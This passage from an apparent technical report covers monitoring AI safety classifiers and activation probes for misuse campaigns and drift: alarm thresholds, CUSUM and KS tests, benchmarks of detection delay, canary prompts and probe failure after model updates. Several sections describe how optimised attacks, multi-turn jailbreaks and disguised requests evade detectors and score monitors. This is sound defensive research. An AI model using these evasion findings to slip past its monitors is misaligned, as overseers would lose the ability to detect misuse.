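Longer streams make the threshold easier to estimate. If false alarms arrive at a steady average rate of one a month, about 37% of months have none. Operators can replay month-long streams and set the threshold at the 37th percentile of the streams' maxima. That percentile is near the middle of the data, where estimates are much more stable than in the tails. With 50 independent streams, the resulting rate would typically be between 0.8 and 1.2 false alarms a month. At a million prompts a day, this requires 1.5 billion scores, but operators can resample scores they already have without running the language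 model again.

Replays can't make up for an unrepresentative reference, because streams resampled from the same few weeks share whatever was unusual about those weeks. Martin and colleagues warn that their method assumes the data are stable when there is no change to detect, and gradual shifts would violate that assumption. The best check on the threshold is to test it on traffic from a separate period that wasn't used for calibration.

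### Minimum effect sizes and repeated crossings

Operators can reduce alerts further by requiring a change to be large as well as statistically significant. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, gives the example of an AI assistant with a true hallucination rate of 28%, whose team wants an alarm only when the rate exceeds 30%. Each week an automated judge assesses 100 simulated conversations and people review 20 of them. Running a new test every week raised four false alarms in 50 weeks without drift. A sequential monitor that accounts for repeated checks raised none, although at its 70% confidence level it had up to a 30% chance of ever raising one.

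In a second simulation, the true rate started to rise after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The sequential monitor did not raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate was about 55%. It averages all weeks since the start, so the early normal weeks held the average down. A monitor that restarts, such as CUSUM, would avoid much of this delay. The weekly test raised a false alarm in week 10, before the drift began.

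A minimum effect size can let a small misuse campaign go unnoticed indefinitely. The example service normally has 1,000 flags a day. If operators ignore rises of less than 25%, they will miss a campaign that adds 200 flagged prompts a day, even though 1,200 flags is more than six standard deviations above normal. It is safer to apply the minimum only to urgent alerts and still log smaller significant changes. Setting the minimum separately for each language or product also helps.

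Another option is to wait for several crossings in a row. If hourly tests are independent and each has a false-alarm chance p, three in a row have a chance of p³. The threshold for each test can then be much lower. For the chart that normally counts 42 flags an hour, three consecutive hours with at least 57 flags meet the same monthly budget as one hour with 74. The effect on the delay depends on the attack:

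| Change in flag rate | One hour with 74 flags | Three hours in a row with 57 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.2 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Rises by half | 12 hours | 5 hours |

The three-hour rule slows the response to large attacks but speeds it up for moderate ones, because moderate attacks rarely reach the higher threshold. An attacker who works for two hours and then pauses would evade it. The rule also assumes that each test uses separate data. If operators update a 24-hour window every hour, consecutive windows share 23 hours of traffic, so one random burst can produce three crossings. The same caution applies to Persist-3, a persistence rule discussed below under benign drift.

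### Log entries, tickets and pages

Not every alarm needs an immediate response. Engineers who run large web services usually separate pages, which interrupt the person on call, from tickets, which can wait for working hours. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* says that no alert can combine perfect precision and recall with instant detection and reset without overwhelming staff with alerts. With separate levels, engineers can choose a different compromise among these goals for each degree of urgency.

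Google's workbook chapter, *Alerting on SLOs*, bases alerts on an error budget, the number of failures that a service's reliability target allows. Iwamoto (2023), in a Japanese talk on such alerts, reproduces the recommended settings. The system pages staff if a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and opens a ticket if the service uses 10% in three days. The problem must also appear in a shorter window, which is five minutes for the one-hour alert, so that the alert stops soon after the problem ends.

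Misuse monitoring has no equivalent of an acceptable number of failures, but operators can set a separate false-alarm budget for each level. The table shows the results for the chart with 42 flags an hour. Each budget covers all 200 charts, and the last two columns give the average wait for an alarm after a change.

| Level | False alarms allowed | Flags in one hour | Rate doubles | Rate rises by half |
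|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | five a day | 64 | 1.0 hours | 2 hours |
| Ticket | one a week | 71 | 1.1 hours | 6 hours |
| Page | one a quarter | 75 | 1.2 hours | 15 hours |

When the flag rate doubles, every alarm level triggers within about an hour, so the strict limit on false pages adds almost no delay. A moderate attack triggers a log entry quickly but takes most of a day to trigger a page. These figures assume that prompts are independent, so thresholds for live use should be set from replayed sessions.

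The short confirming window works poorly when flags are rare. Even after the flag rate doubles, a five-minute window contains only about seven flags on average, so a rule that requires at least seven would hold back a justified page almost half the time.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a service faces one real campaign a quarter and its monitor raises one false alarm a week. If the monitor catches every campaign, staff investigate 13 false alarms for each real one, so about one alarm in 14 is real. If it catches only half of campaigns, the share falls to one in 27. A stricter threshold that still caught every campaign would raise the share to one in four if it cut false alarms to one a month, and to one in two if it cut them to one a quarter.

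A false discovery rate of 10% would be very demanding here because it would allow only one false alarm for every nine campaigns, or fewer than one every two years.

One real alarm in fourteen may still be acceptable. If each investigation takes half a day, staff spend seven days for every campaign they find. That is worthwhile if the campaign was helping people make weapons, but perhaps not if it was producing spam. The greater danger is that staff stop taking alarms seriously after a dozen false ones. Martin and colleagues mention this alert fatigue as a reason to control false alarms in patient monitoring.

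The cost of a missed or late detection should therefore set the budget. Halme and Koivunen describe a classic criterion by Shiryaev that adds the probability of a false alarm to the expected delay multiplied by a weight λ. A similar calculation works for a monitor that runs continuously. Let C be the cost of investigating a false alarm, h the harm per hour of an undetected campaign, r the number of campaigns per hour and I the information that an hour of traffic carries about the attack. With an average run length of γ hours, the cost per hour is roughly

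C/γ + r · h · ln γ / I,

which is smallest at γ = C · I / (r · h). More frequent or more harmful campaigns justify more false alarms, and expensive investigations justify fewer.

For a doubled flag rate, I is about 16 units per hour. If there is one campaign a quarter and an hour of undetected misuse is as bad as 100 investigations, the best γ is about 350 hours, or one false alarm every two weeks. If the campaign raises the flag rate by 50%, I is about 4.5 and the best γ is about four days. Nobody can estimate h precisely, but the delay isn't very sensitive to it. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about nine minutes for a doubled flag rate and half an hour for a 50% rise.

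The formula assumes that harm grows steadily with time. It could grow faster, for example if attackers share a working jailbreak. Halme and Koivunen describe Poor's solution for harm that grows exponentially with delay. It adds a constant to every step of the CUSUM chart so that the chart climbs faster.

Operators can also split the false-alarm budget unevenly across charts. If ten of the 200 charts track the most dangerous topics, operators can give those ten half of the budget of one false alarm per month. The threshold for those ten then falls from 4.35 to 3.8 standard deviations, while the threshold for the other 190 rises only to about 4.5.

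## What have these monitors caught and missed in experiments?

In published experiments, score monitors detect large, sudden changes quickly. They do much worse when attacks make up a small share of the traffic or get the same scores as benign prompts. The largest set of tests comes from Leong, who published it in June 2026 and reran it in October after finding errors in his code. He monitored four text classifiers, none of which is an activation probe.

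### The 800-run benchmark

Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models that Leong trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that their developers built for content moderation. He tested each classifier with five kinds of shifted prompts:

- harmful prompts that the language model GPT-4o had reworded
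- prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- long texts with a harmful passage inside
- jailbreaks from public collections
- optimised attacks, which are harmful prompts that an automated search has altered to get a low score

The experiment ran each combination of classifier and shift 40 times, using 20 random seeds at each of two window sizes, 100 and 200 scores. In every run, the classifier scored 500 benign prompts and then 300 shifted ones. The KS monitor froze the first window of scores as its reference and compared later windows with it. A separate control stream contained only benign prompts. Leong counts a run as a "control-validated detection" if the monitor's first alarm came after the shifted prompts began and the control stream triggered no alarm. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) met this standard.

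The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, which noisy thresholds make more likely. In 68 of them the first alarm came before any shifted prompt had arrived, and in 45 the control stream triggered an alarm (seven runs had both problems). No shift was missed, since all 800 shifted streams triggered an alarm at some point. DeBERTa had its lowest success rate with optimised attacks (27 of 40 runs), but that doesn't show that these attacks are harder to detect, because prompts that haven't arrived yet can't cause an alarm.

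The table gives the average number of shifted prompts before the alarm in the successful runs.

| Classifier | Reworded | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Most of the shorter delays are close to the minimum the method allows. In a window of 100, each shifted prompt that scores above every reference score raises the KS statistic by about 0.01. In one of Leong's DeBERTa tests the alarm threshold was 0.292, so it would take about 29 such prompts to trigger an alarm. The longer delays for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma suggest that many shifted prompts changed those models' scores only slightly.

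Which attacks are hardest to detect also depends on the classifier. Optimised attacks were the slowest to detect with DeBERTa but the quickest with Llama Guard. Leong concludes that operators should tune a monitor for each classifier separately, though he didn't test whether this improves results.

Some of the shifted prompts did not match their labels. The software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 long texts contained only harmless introductions. The monitor still raised alarms within 25 to 47 prompts, so it was mostly detecting a harmless change of style. GPT-4o also refused to reword some harmful prompts, and its refusals ended up among the test prompts. In the samples Leong reviewed, refusals made up 14–20% of the reworded prompts and 20–30% of the Singlish ones. Removing the refusals he could identify from the reworded prompts hardly changed DeBERTa's average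 delay.

The coding error inflated the KS statistic when scores were tied. Safety classifiers can produce such ties because they give many benign prompts nearly identical scores close to zero. Correcting the error raised the number of successful runs by only one, from 693 to 694.

A bigger limitation is that the traffic changed from entirely benign to mostly harmful between one prompt and the next. In a further test with real jailbreaks, the monitor detected 17 of 20 shifts, but the jailbreaks also arrived all at once and in no chronological order. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used more realistic data, ten months of time-stamped benign prompts and jailbreaks, to test detectors that adapt to new attacks. One detector trained on human labels for the first month and then retrained on its own labels. It performed as well as a model trained on real labels throughout.

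A drift monitor may have a very different delay with an activation probe than with these text classifiers, because the delay depends on how far the detector's scores move, and a probe can score the same material quite differently. When Alfano and colleagues set both kinds of detector to flag at most 5% of benign validation data, their probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and a monitor that read the text detected 72.7%. The window calculation still applies to probes, because the KS statistic is computed the same way for any detector's scores. Operators can measure the delay for their own probe by adding known attacks to replayed benign traffic.

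### Attacks mixed into ordinary traffic

Leong also simulated streams of 5,000 prompts in which 4% to 30% were attacks, running 20 streams for each attack percentage. He drew the attack scores from a bell curve fitted to DeBERTa's scores for reworded prompts. He set the thresholds to target false alarms in 5% of benign streams.

| Monitor | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
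|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

KS detected only 55% of attacks when they made up 12% of prompts. On average, an attack of that size raises the KS statistic by at most 0.12, so an alarm requires several attack prompts to fall close together by chance. CUSUM adds up evidence over a much longer period. When attacks made up 4% of prompts, it needed 931 prompts, about 37 of which were attack prompts.

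CUSUM and EWMA might detect shares smaller than 4%, the smallest in the simulation. But the simulation made detection easier by using artificial scores modelled on one classifier and starting every monitor when the attack began. Each share was tested on only 20 streams, so an observed detection rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 60%.

Misuse in real traffic is usually much rarer than 4%. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) estimates that 0.90% of user turns contain mistreatment, which includes both hostility towards the AI system and attempts to override its safeguards. Its word list flagged 6,403 turns as jailbreak attempts, about 0.4% of the total, before correcting for mistaken matches. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related jailbreaks refused only 0.05% of queries in their shadow deployment. A single new misuse campaign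 would normally be a fraction of these totals.

The simulation allows a rough estimate of the delay for smaller attacks. When the attack's share of traffic fell from 12% to 4%, CUSUM's delay rose about tenfold, close to the ninefold increase expected if the delay grows with the inverse square of the share. By that rule, detecting an attack at a 0.1% share would take about 1.5 million prompts, or a day and a half in the example service, which receives a million prompts a day. CUSUM also raised false alarms in 6% of the simulation's benign streams, which would mean 12 false alarms a day in that service. The operators would therefore need a stricter threshold, which would make the delay longer.

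The CUSUM chart of flags described earlier needed only about 45,000 prompts to detect an attack of the same size, because ordinary variation among lower scores doesn't affect it. The comparison assumes that the detector flags every attack prompt.

Leong ran another test in which the attack's share rose gradually over 50 prompts. When it levelled off at 20%, his scan martingale detected 93% of attacks on DeBERTa, while KS detected between 67% and 87%, depending on how he calibrated its threshold. But on Llama Guard, the scan martingale detected 13% and KS detected 97%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a much larger advantage for the scan martingale on DeBERTa, but he could not reproduce it and now claims no advantage in detection.

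### Embeddings and a withdrawn claim

Monitors can also compare a classifier's internal representations of prompts. Leong did this by applying the MMD test to embeddings, the activations in the last layer before the classifier's output. The test detected the shift in all 120 streams he tried, which covered the four classifiers, three kinds of shift and ten seeds. The false-alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, based on only 30 benign windows per classifier.

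The perfect detection rate is weak evidence about real attacks, because the script tested only full windows that began at the shift. Every window it compared with the benign reference therefore contained only shifted prompts, and every detection delay was exactly 100 prompts. If an attack filled only 1% of a window, dilution would make its signal 10,000 times weaker.

An earlier version of the paper also claimed that a betting test was better than KS at detecting attacks mixed into benign traffic. The test bets that the average score has moved away from the reference average, and it keeps all the evidence since the start of the stream. In the 30% mixture described earlier, the betting test detected all ten streams, while KS with 100 reference scores detected only four. However, the betting test took its reference average from 500 scores. With the same 500 scores, KS also detected all ten,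 with an average delay of 72 prompts compared with 123 for the betting test. KS was faster on average for sudden shifts too (28 prompts against 36), and the claim was withdrawn.

He also found that the code behind the earlier figures had checked whether the reference value lay inside an interval around the running average, instead of running a betting test. These mistakes are easy to make when comparing monitors, so a fair comparison should give every method the same reference data and the same measured false-alarm rate.

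### Attacks that get benign scores

Song's theorem on representation blindness implies that a monitor that uses only scores cannot detect an attack whose scores are distributed like those of benign prompts. An attacker who evades the detector therefore usually evades the score monitor too, even without knowing that the monitor exists.

Leong tested the monitors with 22 optimised attacks that had succeeded against DeBERTa. DeBERTa had scored almost all the original prompts as harmful, but it gave the altered versions scores close to zero. DeBERTa's KS monitor detected the attacks in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard, which the attacks did not target, gave the same altered prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for benign prompts. Its monitor detected the attacks in 14 of 40 runs.

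Llama Guard's low detection rate suggests the test was hard for any monitor, so evasion probably explains only part of DeBERTa's result. The runs also reused the same 22 prompts, and the 1,000-character limit cut off the altered part of four, which DeBERTa scored at 0.75 or higher. The test illustrates the blind spot but can't show how often it would matter in practice.

The same problem exists outside language models. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists it as a known weakness of monitoring fraud scores with PSI and KS, since skilled fraudsters can design transactions that get ordinary scores. Monitors can also miss a drop in performance that no attacker caused. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) changed the relationship between two variables in a simulated dataset, and the classifier's precision fell substantially, but KS and Jensen–Shannon monitors on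 those two variables raised no alarm.

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that a CUSUM monitor missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks of this kind and flagged 15.1% of the conversations in which no jailbreak succeeded.

An attack may be detectable in a model's embeddings even when it isn't in the scores. Leong trained a simple classifier to distinguish DeBERTa's embeddings of optimised attacks from those of benign prompts, and it separated them almost perfectly. The same method found little difference between two random halves of the benign data. This suggests that an MMD monitor might detect some attacks that evade DeBERTa, but Leong did not run MMD on the 22 attacks that succeeded.

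### Internal scores and successful jailbreaks

Detectors that read a model's internal computations can have a similar weakness. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a harmfulness score for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The score comes from the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, so it is related to the activation probes in this report but is not a standard linear probe. It uses only the prompt, before the model begins to answer.

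In one experiment, researchers tested 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, each in a plain version and in one disguised with a jailbreak. Disguising the harmful requests raised the share that the model answered harmfully from 5% to 27%. It also made them harder to tell from benign requests, lowering the score's AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803.

More worryingly, among the 100 disguised harmful requests, the 27 that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure only 22% of the time (an AUROC of 0.220). With a threshold intended to flag 5% of benign prompts, the detector caught 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

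This means that a campaign may become less visible in the flag rate as it becomes more effective. If attackers replaced failed prompts like these with the same number of successful ones, the share flagged would fall by about two-thirds.

Luo and colleagues also found the reversal with four other internal signals, including one based on how likely the model was to begin a refusal. It was even stronger on a Qwen model (AUROC 0.078), though only ten attacks succeeded there. On Mistral, which answers most harmful requests even when they aren't disguised, the AUROC was close to chance. Automated judges decided which attacks had succeeded. On Llama, a second judge counted 14 successes where the first had counted 27, but the AUROC was 0.220 with both.

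The paper's hypothesis is that a disguise weakens the internal features that the score relies on and separately makes the model more willing to comply. The activations still contained information about which attacks would work. A classifier trained on attack outcomes, using the same internal features, reached an AUROC of 0.930, and 0.875 on types of disguise absent from its training data. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by training probes on successful attacks as well as on harmful requests.

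Scoring the model's answer probably helps too. Alfano and colleagues built a probe for Beam that scores the answer as the model writes it. They replayed recorded attacks on Beam and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. The attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, so the probe flagged about 93% of the attacks that had worked. A successful attack has to produce harmful text, which is evidence that a score based only on the prompt can't use. Attackers can't respond to a detector in a replay, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would resist attempts to evade it.

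Luo and colleagues also studied a kind of failure that score monitors are better placed to detect. When they moved from their original test data to WildJailbreak, another collection of harmful and benign prompts, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts flagged, fell much more, from 0.925 to 0.559 at the old threshold. Choosing a new threshold with some labelled WildJailbreak prompts raised it to 0.664. Many scores had moved relative to the threshold, so the score distribution had changed.

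### Disagreement with a second classifier

An attack that lowers one detector's score often leaves another's high, so Leong used a second classifier to look for attacks that had evaded DeBERTa. He calls this classifier a canary, but it is unrelated to canary prompts.

Of 100 optimised attacks, 49 ended with a DeBERTa score below 0.5. Leong compared each score with Llama Guard's and raised an alarm if the difference was larger than it was for 95% of clean prompts. This caught 37 of the 49 (75.5%). When he added random text of the same length instead of an optimised attack, the alarm rate was only 12.2%, so strange text alone doesn't explain the result. Replacing Llama Guard with Text-Moderation caught 46 of the 49, although Text-Moderation has the same architecture as DeBERTa. Using both Llama Guard and Text-Moderation caught 48.

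At a million prompts a day, the 5% of clean prompts that exceed this threshold would produce about 50,000 alarms. A better use of the method is to monitor how often the two classifiers disagree, where a low false-positive rate matters more than catching every attack. Leong also tried the language model gpt-4o-mini as the second classifier, counting a disagreement only if gpt-4o-mini scored a prompt at 0.5 or above and DeBERTa scored it below 0.5. This rule caught 41 of the 49 attacks and flagged seven of 1,000 benign prompts.

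Suppose that 1,000 attacks a day evade the first detector, which is 0.1% of the traffic, and that prompts are independent:

| Second classifier | Normal disagreements per day | Added by the attack | Size of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, difference in scores | 50,000 | about 700 | 3 standard deviations |
| gpt-4o-mini, opposite verdicts | 7,000 | about 830 | 10 standard deviations |

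At the prices Leong paid, running gpt-4o-mini on every prompt would cost about $33 a day. A stronger second model, which would also have to run on every prompt, might cost far more. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with an external classifier improved detection in Anthropic's two-stage system. Such systems don't provide this comparison automatically, because the second classifier never receives attacks that the probe scores low.

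Operators could run the second classifier on a random sample of the remaining traffic, but detection would be much slower. In the example, a 1% sample would contain about eight extra disagreements a day on top of the usual 70, which is within chance variation. After 30 days, the excess would be about 250 on top of 2,100, or more than five standard deviations.

The method also works less well in other languages. With Spanish versions of the 49 attacks, gpt-4o-mini caught 31 instead of 41.

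The monitor fails completely if both classifiers give an attack a low score. None of 50 attacks that evaded DeBERTa evaded Llama Guard, which suggests that attacks on one classifier don't easily transfer to a different one. Attackers who can inspect both classifiers do better. When Leong optimised attacks against two closely related versions of DeBERTa at once, six of the 13 prompts that both versions originally scored as harmful ended up scoring below 0.5 on both.

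Some harmful requests get past both kinds of detector without such access. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested Latent Guard, a monitor that reads a model's internal states, alongside Llama Guard 3. For each of three language models, it found between 366 and 568 persuasively phrased harmful requests that the model answered and neither detector flagged, so comparing the two detectors would not have revealed them.

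## What can a fixed set of canary prompts show?

Canary prompts are a fixed, private set of prompts that operators replay through the system at intervals. A probe computes each score from its weights and the model's activations. If the text of a prompt and the probe's weights stay the same, a changed score must come from the model, the prompt template or the serving software. Changes in user behaviour can't cause it.

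Replaying canary prompts only works if they take the same path as users' prompts. *Provider-Side Safety Drift*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co about models that start refusing more requests, describes teams whose tests kept passing because the tests ran against a different model version from the one users were getting.

The word "canary" has two other meanings in this field. In a canary release, engineers send a small share of real traffic to a new version before releasing it to everyone. Leong uses the word for his second classifier. Both methods use live prompts, so their results also change when the users change.

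### Comparing each prompt with itself

Reusing the same prompts makes small changes easier to detect. Some benign prompts always score higher than others, and a comparison of two fresh samples includes this variation twice. Suppose that logits have standard deviation σ, and that a prompt's logits before and after an update have correlation ρ. The difference between the two average logits then has a variance of

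2σ²/n for two fresh samples of n prompts, and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for the same n prompts.

At ρ = 0.95, reusing the same prompts makes the variance 20 times smaller than drawing fresh ones. With 200 prompts, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in the average logit equals one standard error if the prompts are fresh and 4.5 standard errors if they are reused.

A fixed set of prompts also makes changes in flag counts easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 benign prompts normally produce ten flags and an update raises this to 20. If the two counts came from separate samples, a difference of ten would be only about 2.2 standard deviations. But if the prompts are the same, and the original ten are still flagged along with ten new ones, then all ten changes are in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, this would happen only about once in 500 times.

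The same prompt can get slightly different scores each time it is replayed, so operators need to know how much variation is normal. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that other requests in the same batch and differences between processors slightly change a model's output probabilities. They sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 public model endpoints for more than four months and compared neighbouring windows of 24 replies. They counted a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes.

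In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and none of the providers the researchers contacted gave details of what had changed.

Replays can also detect accidental faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure that went undetected for weeks in 2025, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. If a fault affects a random 16% of requests, one replay will probably miss it, but 20 replays have a 97% chance of hitting it at least once. Operators should therefore spread their canary prompts over many servers.

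### Sixteen public model updates

A canary chart can show that scores changed, but operators mainly want to know how the detector's error rates changed. The most direct evidence comes from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, which Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim published in November 2026. They trained linear probes on one model's activations and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the probes to the model's successor, with the weights and threshold unchanged, and tested both models on the same prompts.

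The study covers 16 updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim tested two of them on two datasets, which makes 18 headline results, or cells. Each cell averages over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into a part that sets the threshold and a part that tests it. Shire and Kim call a cell damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. Eleven of the 18 cells were damaged, ten by a rise and one by a fall. The table shows six of the 18.

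| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to fine-tuned | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
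| OLMo-2 7B, preference-tuned to final | 1.1 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) No other headline cell had a larger change in AUROC. On a service with a million benign prompts a day, false positives would increase from about 10,000 to 151,000. The probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts, as if someone had lowered the threshold. Detection rose in all ten cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled.

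The case in the last row is more dangerous. The detection rate fell from 0.738 to 0.365, and the false-positive rate fell to about an eighteenth of its old value. The flag rate on live traffic would suddenly drop, which operators could mistake for a fall in misuse. AUROC would not reveal the problem, because most harmful prompts still scored above most benign ones.

Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate barely changed. After the switch, it was between 0.9995 and 1.0029 times its old value.

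The study had two phases, with very different results. Eight of the nine cells were damaged in Phase 1 and three of the nine in Phase 2. But the phases differ in several ways at once:

- Phase 1 always started from a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, and six of its seven updates turned that model into an assistant. Phase 2 mostly covered new versions of existing assistants and later steps in their training.
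- Phase 1 gave the models raw text, while Phase 2 used each assistant's chat template.
- The researchers chose the Phase 2 updates by a rule fixed in advance. No written rule for the Phase 1 choices survives.

The gap therefore can't be attributed to the kind of update. Phase 2 is probably the better guide for a company that updates an assistant already in service. Its four late training steps caused no damage, and the new false-positive rate was between 0.78 and 1.06 times the old one.

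Templates complicate Phase 2 as well. In three of its updates, the text around the user's message changed along with the model, and two of those three cells were damaged. One was the update from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1, which adds a default system message. Of two probes reading the same layer, the one that averaged over the user's tokens had its false-positive rate rise to 2.25 times its old value, while the one that read the last position in the template had its rate fall by half. Operators therefore can't assume that an update will affect even closely related probes in the same way.

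Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves, which separates the effect of the training data from other changes. Across the model's layers, the false-positive rate typically missed its target by a factor of about 10 after 25 training steps on a safety dataset, compared with about 1.6 after 25 steps on general instructions. Longer training did not increase the error, though they used only one random seed per dataset. If this result holds more widely, a developer who retrains a model to resist a new jailbreak could shift the detector's scores in the same week as the attack.

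### The two-moment model

Most of these changes have a simple description. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before an update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The two-moment model assumes that the update only moved and stretched the distribution, so that an old score x becomes

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀.

The modelled false-positive rate is the share of values x′ at or above the operating threshold T. In Phase 2, the model reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cells (90.5%), which included several layers for each update. The rate barely changed in many of those cells, which made them easy to reproduce. Among the 22 cells where it did change, the model was within that factor in 17, compared with nine for a simpler version that ignored the change in spread. The model uses the new scores of the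 same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, so it can be used to explain a change but not to forecast one.

The estimated-rate check turns the same idea into an alarm. Operators replay the benign prompts that originally set the threshold, calculate the new mean and standard deviation, and treat both distributions as bell curves:

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Q(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It requires no new labels, and Shire and Kim tested its verdicts against different benign prompts from those used to calculate G.

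For example, suppose benign logits have mean −4 and standard deviation 1.5. The threshold that flags 1% of them is T = −4 + 2.33 × 1.5 = −0.51. An update then moves the mean to −3.4 and the standard deviation to 1.65. The threshold is now only 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and Q(1.75) is 4.0%, so G is about 4 and the check raises an alarm. If only the mean had moved, the rate would have been 2.7%. If the scores of harmful prompts moved and stretched in the same way, AUROC would not change.

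The same update does more damage at stricter thresholds:

| False-positive rate before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.72% | 7.2 |

Shire and Kim saw a similar pattern. When they used a 5% target instead of 1%, the largest ratio fell from 17.4 to 5.2, and the number of damaged cells fell from 11 to 6 out of 18. They did not test a 0.1% target, but a detector with such a strict threshold could be even more fragile.

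### Which statistic to use on canary scores

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 cells from Phase 1, covering many layers of each model. On average, 103 of these cells were damaged and 53 were not.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Count of benign prompts above the threshold | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| KS test on benign scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |
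| AUROC rule | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The AUROC rule raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or drops below 0.70. It flagged two cells in total, so it missed almost all the damage. The KS test missed the least damage but raised an alarm for nearly half of the harmless updates.

The scores had probably changed when those KS alarms fired, but the changes had little effect on the false-positive rate. With 1,000 scores in each sample and a 5% significance level, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations is enough to reach the KS critical value. If the scores are normally distributed, the same shift raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%. A general drift test therefore also alarms on harmless updates. To check whether the operating threshold still works, operators should measure the false-positive rate at that threshold.

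Counting flags worked about as well as estimating the flag rate, which requires assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. In eight of the nine Phase 1 headline cells, the scores had a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. Estimation helps most when the canary set is small. With 200 benign prompts and a 1% target flag rate, only two flags are expected, and the estimate separated damaged from undamaged cells better than the count did.

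If the false-positive rate has moved, operators can reset the threshold with the same stored benign prompts. In the nine Phase 1 headline cells, this brought the rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold did not always restore detection. In the cell with the largest rise, the probe flagged 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

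### Updates that damage the ranking

Other research has found larger losses in AUROC, which a new threshold can't repair. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) froze linear probes for four tasks, including harmfulness and private data, and applied them to updated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model. The benchmark has 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and random seed.

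The type of update mattered most. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of combinations. LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, did so in about 43%, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. Losses also varied by task. Across all updates, 57% of probes for private data lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of harmfulness probes and 8% of probes that separated unsafe prompts from similar safe ones.

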